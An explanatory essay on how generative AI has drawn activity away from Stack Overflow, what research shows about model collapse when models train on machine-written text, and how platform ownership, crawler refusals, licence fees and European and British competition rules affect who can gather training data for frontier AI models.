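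In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) estimated what Stack Overflow's traffic would have been without ChatGPT. They used a weighted mixture of sites, drawn from the 1,000 most visited, whose traffic had closely followed Stack Overflow's before ChatGPT's release. After the release, Stack Overflow received about a million fewer visitors a day than this estimate, a loss of 12%. Questions on its 50 most popular topics also fell markedly compared with the same months a year earlier, mainly in topics such as Python, where a chatbot can often supply working code. Reddit's forums on the same subjects showed no decline. Burtch, Lee and Chen suggest that people go to Reddit partly for company, which a chatbot replaces less easily.

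These studies find that ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow, but they cover only the first few months. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues couldn't extend their comparison because better chatbots soon reached Russia and China and got better at mathematics. This leaves no unaffected group for measuring the much larger fall since 2023. The evidence that AI caused that fall is mostly timing, though it is hard to think of another cause large enough. In Stack Overflow's surveys, the share of developers who use AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, and the share using agents rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in April 2026.

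### Whether experts or newcomers are leaving

Findings differ on who stopped contributing. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that, relative to the comparison sites, posts fell by about 8% among first-time contributors, about 22% among people with one to 100 earlier posts, and about 15% among experts, who had more than 100. Burtch and colleagues concluded that newer users were leaving, from a rise in the average age of the accounts asking questions.

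The studies may disagree partly because their methods differ. Someone who opened an account in 2015 and never posted counts as a new user in the first study and an old one in the second. One study also used other sites as its comparison, while the other used the previous year.

Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found that those with the highest reputation scores withdrew disproportionately and at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). Comparing people with high and low reputations on one site can show who left fastest, but by itself it is weaker evidence of the cause, since everyone on the site could use ChatGPT.

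In August 2026 Junlei Du and colleagues published a study of seven other Stack Exchange communities. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) reports that newcomers became less likely to stay after ChatGPT's release. Where AI gives the best answers, the share of newcomers still taking part a year later fell by nearly half, while regular members mostly stayed.

Stack Overflow's loss of beginners may have contributed to its loss of experienced users. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced users cut back on answers more than on questions, and suggest that they had less reason to write answers that fewer people would read. If so, the experts lost their audience when beginners moved to chatbots. Developers who train on the site lose more from the experts' departure, since experts write the answers and correct other people's, but over time a site without beginners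 will also have fewer experts.

### Stack Overflow's reply

On October 28, 2026, the news that Stack Overflow was receiving fewer than 1,000 questions a month drew about 700 comments on the technology forum Hacker News. The company responded the next day with a post titled "The reports of Stack Overflow's death are greatly exaggerated". Its senior vice president of community argued that critics mistake "a change in how people access knowledge" for the loss of the knowledge itself, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). In the company's 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions. Others reported asking harder questions and using the site to check what an AI had told them. The company also said that its answers help train and improve AI tools, and that it sells other products to businesses.

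The reply is convincing about the company, which can earn money from its archive and business software for years, but it doesn't dispute the count. The questions may be harder now, and Burtch and colleagues found signs of this in 2023, though they measured only the share of long words. But 969 questions a month is about 32 a day for all of programming. Software keeps changing, so an archive that gains so little becomes less useful each year to readers and to the AI developers who pay for it.

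### Model collapse

If people write less and AI models write more, future models will learn increasingly from the output of earlier ones. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can cause model collapse, in which a model first loses rare information and later produces output so uniform that it barely resembles the original data.

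When models are trained on the output of earlier models, rare information disappears first. Suppose a forum has 100 answers about printers, one of which describes an unusual fault. A model that learns these proportions perfectly will describe the fault in 1% of its answers. The developer uses it to generate 100 new answers and trains a second model on those alone. The chance that none of them mentions the fault is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, neither the second model nor any after it can describe the fault. If the fault does appear, the next round carries a similar risk. After five rounds, the chance that the fault has disappeared is nearly three-quarters, even if every model learns the proportions in its training data perfectly.

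Shumailov and colleagues tested this with a small language model and text from Wikipedia, training each later generation only on the previous model's output. Over several generations, perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better, rose by 20 to 28 points from a starting value of 34. In one example, given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation continued it with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original data each time, performance worsened only slightly.

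In the printer example, the developer could keep the original 100 answers and add each new batch to them. The unusual fault would then stay in the training set whatever the models wrote. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested this in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), using small language models trained on children's stories. Errors grew when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the outputs accumulated alongside the original stories. OpenAI's models had written those original stories, so the experiment shows the benefit of keeping the first dataset, not of human writing in particular.

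The researchers also calculated how error grows in a much simpler model, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If new data replace old, each generation adds as much error as the first, so the error after *n* generations is *n* times the first. If data accumulate, generation *i* adds only about 1/*i*² of the first error, because its new data are a shrinking part of the whole. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the total error stays below about 1.64 times the first. In a middle case, the developer discards the old data but generates a larger set each time, and the error grows slowly without limit. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's.

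| Generations | Replace the data | Replace with ever larger sets | Accumulate (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

Accumulation is closer to what developers do, since they keep old web data when they train new models. In an experiment with pictures of faces, accumulating data kept errors much lower, but the models still stopped producing details such as glasses.

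Later theory seems to contradict this reassuring result. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its developer adds more data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) addresses a different question, whether errors grow from one generation to the next, and concludes that keeping even 1% real data improves the outcome.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Researchers looking at the same graph, in which errors doubled over five generations and then levelled off, had disagreed about whether the models had collapsed. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that developers can readily avoid the catastrophic versions of collapse, but that the loss of rare information is a real threat. Two of the four authors also worked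 on the accumulation study, so they were defending their earlier result.

Work in 2026 has mostly supported this position. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says that collapse is inevitable when developers train only on synthetic data, and that a high enough share of real data is critical to stability. In post-training, *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) found that accumulated synthetic examples can still erode a model's rarer skills. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that languages with little text online are at particular risk, because machine-written text can swamp the small amount people have written, and filters may remove genuine but unusual usage.

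Models have improved quickly even though their developers deliberately use a lot of machine-written text. One likely reason is that developers select and check this text, for example by running generated code against tests. Unchecked bot posts and the lack of new human writing are greater concerns. The old Stack Overflow archive preserves what programmers knew in 2022, but a model can't learn from it about software released in 2026.

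### Whether private sessions can replace public questions

Programmers still run into new problems, but they now describe them to an AI tool. These sessions are numerous and include error messages, test results and users' corrections, which forum threads contain only when someone pastes them in. For a company that owns a popular coding tool and is allowed to train on its sessions, this data probably makes up for much of what Stack Overflow no longer supplies.

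Sessions are a poorer source of explanations. The model writes most of the answers, so the new information comes from the user's code, the computer's error messages and the user's replies. If a new version of a database library had an undocumented fault that corrupted dates, a programmer in 2015 would have asked about it in public, someone who knew the library would have explained the cause, and a third person would have added that the next version fixed it. In 2026, five hundred programmers would run into the fault separately, and their agents would try things until the tests passed. Many of those sessions would contain a workaround, but few would contain the explanation. The company would also have to find these sessions among billions of others, and it usually can't train on the sessions of business customers, who do much of the professional work.

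Other people can't see the sessions. A programmer who searched for the fault two years later would have found the old thread, with its date and comments about which versions it applied to. KIberblick makes the same point about teams, whose members now separately ask their agents the same question and get slightly different answers. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe this as a shift of knowledge from public to private hands, which also gives the owners of leading models an advantage over new competitors.

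GitHub shows signs of a similar change. *Coding Alone?* followed individual programmers and found that the link between their output and their participation in public reviews, comments and discussions has weakened. Contact between people on different projects declined more moderately. The study counted only public activity, so some of the conversation may have moved to private channels.

Models have other public sources of new knowledge. Programmers still publish code, documentation, release notes and bug reports, and an agent can read the manual for a new library without having been trained on that library. Reading the manual works well when it is accurate, but it helps much less with faults the library's authors don't know about, and Stack Overflow was often most useful for those.

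Private sessions can therefore at least partly replace public questions as training material for the companies that run the tools, but they don't provide a record that everyone can read and correct. The test version of Stack Overflow for Agents is an attempt to restore that record by having agents publish what they find. It could work without many human authors if each answer came with a test that others could run, because a passing test adds information the model didn't already have. But the companies whose agents would have to post the answers can keep that information for themselves.

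## Who can assemble the training data for a frontier model

Programming sessions with AI tools now replace many questions that people would have posted publicly. The companies that run the tools keep those sessions, so everyone else has to find training data elsewhere. A frontier model, one at or near the highest general capability of its time, needs trillions of tokens for pre-training and a large supply of more carefully selected examples for post-training. Whether a newcomer can still gather both depends on which sources it can use and what they cost.

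### What each developer can use

Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX own large platforms and train on what people post there. OpenAI and Anthropic own popular AI tools but no large social platform. They train on some of their users' conversations and copy public web pages, and OpenAI also pays several platforms and publishers for content. Developers without a platform or a deal can still use text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) collects eight terabytes of it.

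| Developer | Main sources | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google | YouTube, searches and clicks, web pages, Reddit | YouTube's terms require uploaders to allow training, without payment. Websites can refuse some uses. Google pays Reddit. |
| Meta | Adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram, chatbot conversations | Licence in its terms. Europeans can object. |
| Microsoft | GitHub code, individuals' Copilot sessions, LinkedIn posts | Licence in its terms, with an opt-out for sessions and LinkedIn. Copilot's business customers are exempt. |
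| SpaceX | X posts, Cursor sessions outside Privacy Mode | X's terms name AI training. It is unclear how far Cursor users' permission covers Grok. |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT conversations, Reddit, Stack Overflow, news, web pages | Opt-out for personal accounts. Contracts for licensed content, and fair use for the rest. |
| Anthropic | Claude conversations and coding sessions, books, web pages | Choice for personal accounts. Fair use for web pages, which Reddit disputes in court. |
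| Open-data projects | Openly licensed and public-domain text | Free, subject to licence conditions such as attribution. |

Some companies own both a platform and a competing AI product, which gives them a reason to keep rivals from training on the platform's content. X has barred outside developers from training frontier models on its posts since June 2025. YouTube's policies also bar rival developers from training on its videos, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*. A platform that only sells data, such as Reddit, earns more by selling the same posts to several developers.

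### Reddit's block on other search engines

A platform that sells its data can still favour some buyers over others. Around June 25, 2024, Reddit changed its robots.txt file to refuse all crawlers (Willison, 2024). A month later, Bing, DuckDuckGo, Mojeek and Qwant showed no Reddit results from the previous week, according to 404 Media's *Google Is the Only Search Engine That Works on Reddit Now*. Google still showed them, and Kagi, a paid search engine, did too because it buys part of its index from Google. Willison, a software developer, found that Google's page-testing tool seemed to receive a different version of the file.

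Reddit told 9to5Google that the block was "not at all" related to its Google deal. It said it was talking to several search engines and refused any crawler whose owner wouldn't promise not to use Reddit posts for AI training. Both accounts can be true. The rule applied to everyone, but Google didn't have to make the promise because it had already paid for permission to train. Microsoft runs a search engine and trains models, so it would have had to give up one use of the posts or negotiate a price. Even a small search engine had to ask permission to copy pages it could previously copy freely.

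Reddit's block favored some companies but gave none of them exclusive access, because OpenAI had signed its own deal with Reddit in May. It gave an advantage in AI training to companies that could pay, and it helped Google in search, where Google already handled most of the world's queries.

### Which crawlers websites refuse

Many other websites began refusing AI crawlers at about the same time. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined 14,000 of the web domains behind three open training collections, using archived copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service. They counted a token as restricted if its site completely refused the crawler of at least one AI developer or web archive. Restricted tokens rose from about 1% of the collections in mid-2023 to 5–7% in April 2024. Among the largest sites, which supply much of the best text, the share rose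 from under 3% to 20–33% in a year.

Later counts show that refusals continued. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found in September 2025 that 10.6% of the million most visited websites, and 25.2% of the top thousand, refused OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that 79% of nearly 100 leading British and American news sites refused at least one training crawler in January 2026, compared with 61 of 106 two years earlier. These studies counted different things, so their figures don't form a single trend. According to *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), one earlier study of popular sites found a surge in refusals followed by slower growth, and a few sites that invite AI crawlers.

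The table compares refusals by crawler. Its last column uses figures from Search Engine Journal, which reported on the same news sites as Tobitt.

| Crawler or setting | Tokens from large sites in one collection, April 2024 | Top million websites, September 2025 | Large news sites, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPTBot in the later counts) | 25.9% | 10.6% | 62% |
| Common Crawl | 13.3% | 9.5% | 75% |
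| Anthropic (ClaudeBot in the later counts) | 13.3% | 9.1% | 69% |
| Google's AI setting | 9.8% | 8.9% | 46% |
| Google Search | 1.0% | 4.0% | Not counted |

A site can use the Google-Extended setting to tell Google not to use its pages for Gemini models, but Google's search crawler still copies them. Tobitt explains that the setting doesn't keep the pages out of AI Overviews either. Few sites block the search crawler too, because they would then disappear from Google's results.

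The refusals probably do most harm to developers they weren't aimed at. Common Crawl is the main source for universities and small firms because its files are free. News sites refuse its crawler more often than OpenAI's, presumably because so many AI companies train on its files. OpenAI can sign a contract with a publisher that refuses its crawler. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* admitted OpenAI while refusing its competitors. Google and Meta can train on data from their own platforms regardless of what other websites decide.

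Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, though researchers cited by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it. Obeying it changes the mixture of text a developer gets. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that in one popular dataset drawn from Common Crawl, the share of tokens from highly factual news outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26% between 2020 and 2025. They also found that the share of tokens that passed an automatic test of educational quality rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards.

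Many sites also began refusing crawlers only after their pages had been copied. Over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 in a dataset of educational text came from sites that now refuse Common Crawl, but anyone can still download the older copies. A newcomer therefore has much the same access as Google to the web of 2020, but worse access to the web of 2026.

### Sessions and video

Crawlers can't collect interaction data, so the company with the most popular tool could gain a lasting advantage. Its users' sessions help to improve the tool, and a better tool attracts more users.

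The owner of a popular tool has a larger data advantage in rare situations than in common ones. Suppose a rival has 1% of the 400 million daily requests that Cursor's Tab feature handles, which is 4 million a day, and that one request in ten produces a suggestion. To tell whether a new version of its model raises the acceptance rate from 30% to 31%, the rival needs to show about 17,000 suggestions from each version, so it could run about a dozen such comparisons a day. But if a fault appears once in a million requests, Cursor records it 400 times a day and the rival only four times. Unusual problems are also the ones a programmer can't easily solve alone.

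Video is the other kind of data for which ownership matters most. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4, despite YouTube's rules. At 150 words a minute, a million hours contain about 9 billion words, or 12 billion tokens. The public pool that the daVinci-LLM team assembled was about 600 times as large, so speech from YouTube is useful to a text model but not essential. A model that generates video also needs the images, and few companies besides Google, Meta and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, have video collections of that size.

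### Why the biggest platforms don't have the best models

Owning user content has not decided who leads in AI. Meta and SpaceX both own large social networks, but in late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Of these, only Google owns a large content platform. The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are Chinese and trail the leaders by some months. DeepSeek, which makes some of them, owns no social network.

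This comparison covers only a handful of companies, which also differ in money, chips and staff. It shows that a company can reach the frontier without a platform full of posts, and that such a platform doesn't guarantee success, but it doesn't show that the posts are worthless. OpenAI and Anthropic also started early, when most websites didn't block AI crawlers and few copyright owners had sued AI companies. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books would have bankrupted most newcomers.

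Developers have several partial alternatives to using content they don't own. They can leave it out, which did little harm to the performance of Fan and colleagues' small model except in medicine and on some factual questions. They can also train on machine-written text that a computer has checked, which works best for code and mathematics.

Developers also pay people to write material that the web doesn't contain. Surge AI, which employs specialists to write and grade examples, earned more than $1 billion in 2024, according to Reuters. That is over seven times what Google and OpenAI together reportedly pay Reddit each year. A model may learn more from a doctor's explanation of a diagnosis, written for training and checked by a second doctor, than from a thousand forum posts. But these examples are expensive, so they do little to help small developers.

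A rival can also train on the answers of a leading model, a method called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this, which OpenAI's terms forbid. Distillation gives the rival some of what the leader learned from its users' sessions, without access to the sessions. This weakens the advantage of owning a popular tool, but a company that relies on distillation depends on other companies to make progress first.

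Openly licensed text is the substitute with the fewest legal problems. The Common Pile draws on about 30 sources, including scientific papers, old books, permissively licensed code and answers from Stack Exchange. At about four bytes a token, its eight terabytes hold roughly 2 trillion tokens, a little over a quarter of the daVinci-LLM pool. Kandpal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it and found them competitive with Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size. This is good evidence that developers can build useful models from open text. But Llama 2 came out in 2023, two years before the Common Pile, and a frontier model needs far more text and computing power.

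Training only on openly licensed text doesn't resolve whether the people who wrote it consented to that use. A collection of such text could lawfully include a Stack Overflow answer from 2019, but its author probably never thought about AI training when posting it.

### Licence fees and training costs

Licence fees are a major expense for all but the largest developers, for whom they are minor. The cost of a training run can be estimated from the number of arithmetic operations it takes. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore take one chip 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 69 million hours, and would cost about $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Newer chips may lower the cost.

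Developers spend more on experiments than on the final training run. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024.

Google pays Reddit $60 million a year. OpenAI's deal with News Corp, the owner of the *Wall Street Journal*, was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year, and Amazon reportedly pays the *New York Times* between $20 million and $25 million a year. Licensing all three at those prices would cost about $130 million a year. The table compares these fees with four yearly budgets. The startup's and small firm's budgets are invented, and the university's is what a national AI research institute in the United States typically receives, about $20 million over five years.

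| Who is buying | Yearly budget | Reddit alone ($60 million) | All three ($130 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in 2024 (computing for research) | $5 billion | 1.2% of the budget | 2.6% |
| Well-funded startup | $100 million | 60% | 130% |
| Small firm | $5 million | 12 times the budget | 26 times |
| University institute | $4 million | 15 times | 33 times |

Universities and small firms can't afford to train a frontier model even with free data, so data fees matter more for the smaller models they could otherwise afford. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so a model with 7 billion weights and 2 trillion training tokens needs about 8.4 × 10²² operations. At the same prices, this costs about $117,000. A university could pay that from a large grant, but Google's yearly fee to Reddit is about 500 times as much. The price of data is more likely than the price of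 chips to exclude groups building models for medical research or for languages with few speakers.

Platforms could charge smaller buyers less. Reddit doesn't publish a price for training on its content, and it has allowed some non-commercial research access. A fee set as a share of the developer's revenue would burden newcomers far less. But a small developer still has to find someone at the platform willing to negotiate, and a seller has little reason to spend lawyers' time on a $20,000 contract.

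These costs also create a conflict between paying contributors and keeping the field open to new developers. If ten platforms each charged what Reddit charges Google and passed all of it on to their users, the users would be better off, but a new developer would have to pay $600 million a year.

### What merger review can do

Competition authorities can examine, before a purchase goes through, whether the buyer would gain data that rivals need and can't get elsewhere. In 2014 the European Commission approved Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp partly because plenty of data useful for advertising would remain outside Facebook's control. In 2020 it approved Google's purchase of Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers, on condition that Google kept Europeans' health data out of its advertising systems for ten years and kept giving other apps access to users' data with the users' consent.

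The Fitbit conditions show how a merger review can protect both rivals and users, because the data move only when the user agrees. But they depend on years of monitoring and were written to address advertising. Authorities also have to predict what the data will be useful for. Few people were thinking about AI training when the Commission approved Microsoft's purchase of GitHub in 2018, so it examined whether Microsoft would favour its own programming tools on the site.

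Some deals escape merger review. European merger rules apply when control of a company changes, so a deal such as xAI's merger with X, between two companies Musk already ran, would normally fall outside them. The usual thresholds also depend on the companies' sales, so the purchase of a young platform with a large archive but little revenue can fall below them. Germany and Austria also consider the price of the deal, which brings more of these purchases under review.

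### Limits on combining data inside one company

European law limits what the largest companies can do with data they already hold, including data from platforms they have bought. The Digital Markets Act bars companies that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, from combining personal data from a designated service with data from their other services unless the user has a real choice and consents. The Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 for not giving users a proper alternative to combining their data for advertising.

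The rule prevents a company from using one purchase to gain an advantage everywhere, and it lets users decide. How far it covers AI training is uncertain, since the Cologne court found that Meta's training set didn't break it. The Commission also decided in 2024 not to designate X, so SpaceX can combine X's posts with Cursor's sessions without breaking this rule, though privacy law still applies. The rule makes the owner's collection less useful but doesn't help newcomers get data.

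### The European case over YouTube and search

The European Commission opened a formal antitrust investigation of Google in December 2025. It is examining whether Google unfairly uses publishers' content for AI answers in search and YouTube uploaders' videos for AI training, without paying them or letting them refuse, and whether this gives Google an unfair advantage over rival developers. The Commission has reached no conclusion, and the case has no deadline. Fortune (2025) noted that the case risked antagonising the Trump administration, which the Commission would also have to weigh when deciding on any penalty.

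Suppose Lina, a piano teacher in Ghent, has put 400 lessons on YouTube since 2015. YouTube gives her no way to keep them out of Google's training. Since December 2024 she has been able to let outside companies of her choice train on them, but that setting is off by default, and YouTube's terms still forbid those companies from scraping the videos. If the Commission found that Google had broken the law, it could seek several remedies, each of which would affect her differently.

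It could require Google to let her refuse. Lina would gain control, and Google would lose some of its advantage if many creators refused, but no rival would gain any data. It could require Google to pay her, but only Google would still have the videos, and a smaller platform could find it harder to offer a similar service. Or it could require Google to let rivals train on YouTube on the same terms. Competition would improve, but several more companies would have Lina's lessons without her consent. This last remedy would respect her wishes only if she could refuse each company, including Google.

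On June 3, 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers withhold pages collected for search from AI training, fine-tuning and answers, without ranking them lower in ordinary search results. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web. Reddit, but not the people who post there, could therefore use these controls.

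Some publishers wanted the CMA to make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI. A site could then block the AI crawler at its own server, and Google would never receive a copy for AI. Under the controls the CMA chose, Google copies the page once and has to respect a label on it, so publishers must trust Google and the regulator's checks. The CMA judged that separate crawlers would cost Google and websites more, because small per-site costs add up across Google's index.

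Google introduced a worldwide opt-out from its AI search features on the day of the British order. The European Commission spent the summer asking publishers whether they would use it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*. AI answers now take up the top of many results pages, so a publisher that opts out may lose readers to one that doesn't. In France, a press association has instead asked the competition authority to make Google pay for its AI answers (Stanciuc's *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). Payment would help publishers that can't risk losing readers by opting out, but not those that object to the use itself.

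### Orders to share data

Competition law can also force a company to share data it holds, but European courts have long been reluctant to order this. They have generally required rivals to show that they can't compete without the data, and the success of OpenAI and Anthropic makes that hard to show for YouTube or Facebook. Lawmakers can go further than the courts, as they have with search.

The Digital Markets Act requires Google to share search data with other search engines, and the European Commission set out detailed rules for this on July 16, 2026. Starting in January 2027, Google must share what people searched for, which results they saw and which they clicked, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Chatbots with a search function also qualify to receive the data. The price covers Google's extra costs and a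 reasonable return, with an additional margin only in exceptional cases. American courts are working on similar remedies, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*.

This order tests whether wider access can respect the people in the data. AOL's 2006 release showed how much a list of searches can reveal about one person. The Commission therefore requires Google to remove usernames and exact times, drop searches with rare terms such as full names, and release a record only if at least 1,000 users share its location, device type and language. But removing too much makes the data less useful. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* reports that Google's earlier version had removed between 90% and 100% of the unique searches, and hardly anyone wanted it. Rivals most need the unusual searches because they already know what people mean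 by common ones such as "weather".

The order still does little for someone who wants to build a frontier model. Recipients may not use the data to train general-purpose models. They also need an operating search service with 50,000 monthly users in the EU, and either two years in the business or, if they are new, more than €50 million of investment. These conditions exclude companies that would buy the data only to profile people, but also every university. Searchers don't get to choose whether their data is shared, because the rule relies on anonymising it rather than asking them.

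A public licence could give access to the developers this order leaves out. A government or a group of universities could buy access to an archive such as Reddit's for research, as libraries jointly buy journals. If the 187 American universities with the most research activity shared a fee the size of Google's, each would pay about $321,000 a year, which is less than a large research library spends on journals. Small companies would benefit only if the licence allowed commercial use, which Reddit would have less reason to accept.

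Such a licence would also send the same posts to 187 more places. Dana's deleted post about her miscarriage would have to be removed from every copy, and each university would have to prove that it had done so. The archive could instead stay on one set of servers, where researchers train models without downloading the text, so each post would have to be deleted only once. People who never wanted their posts in a training set would also need a way to refuse before the archive opened, which Reddit doesn't currently offer.
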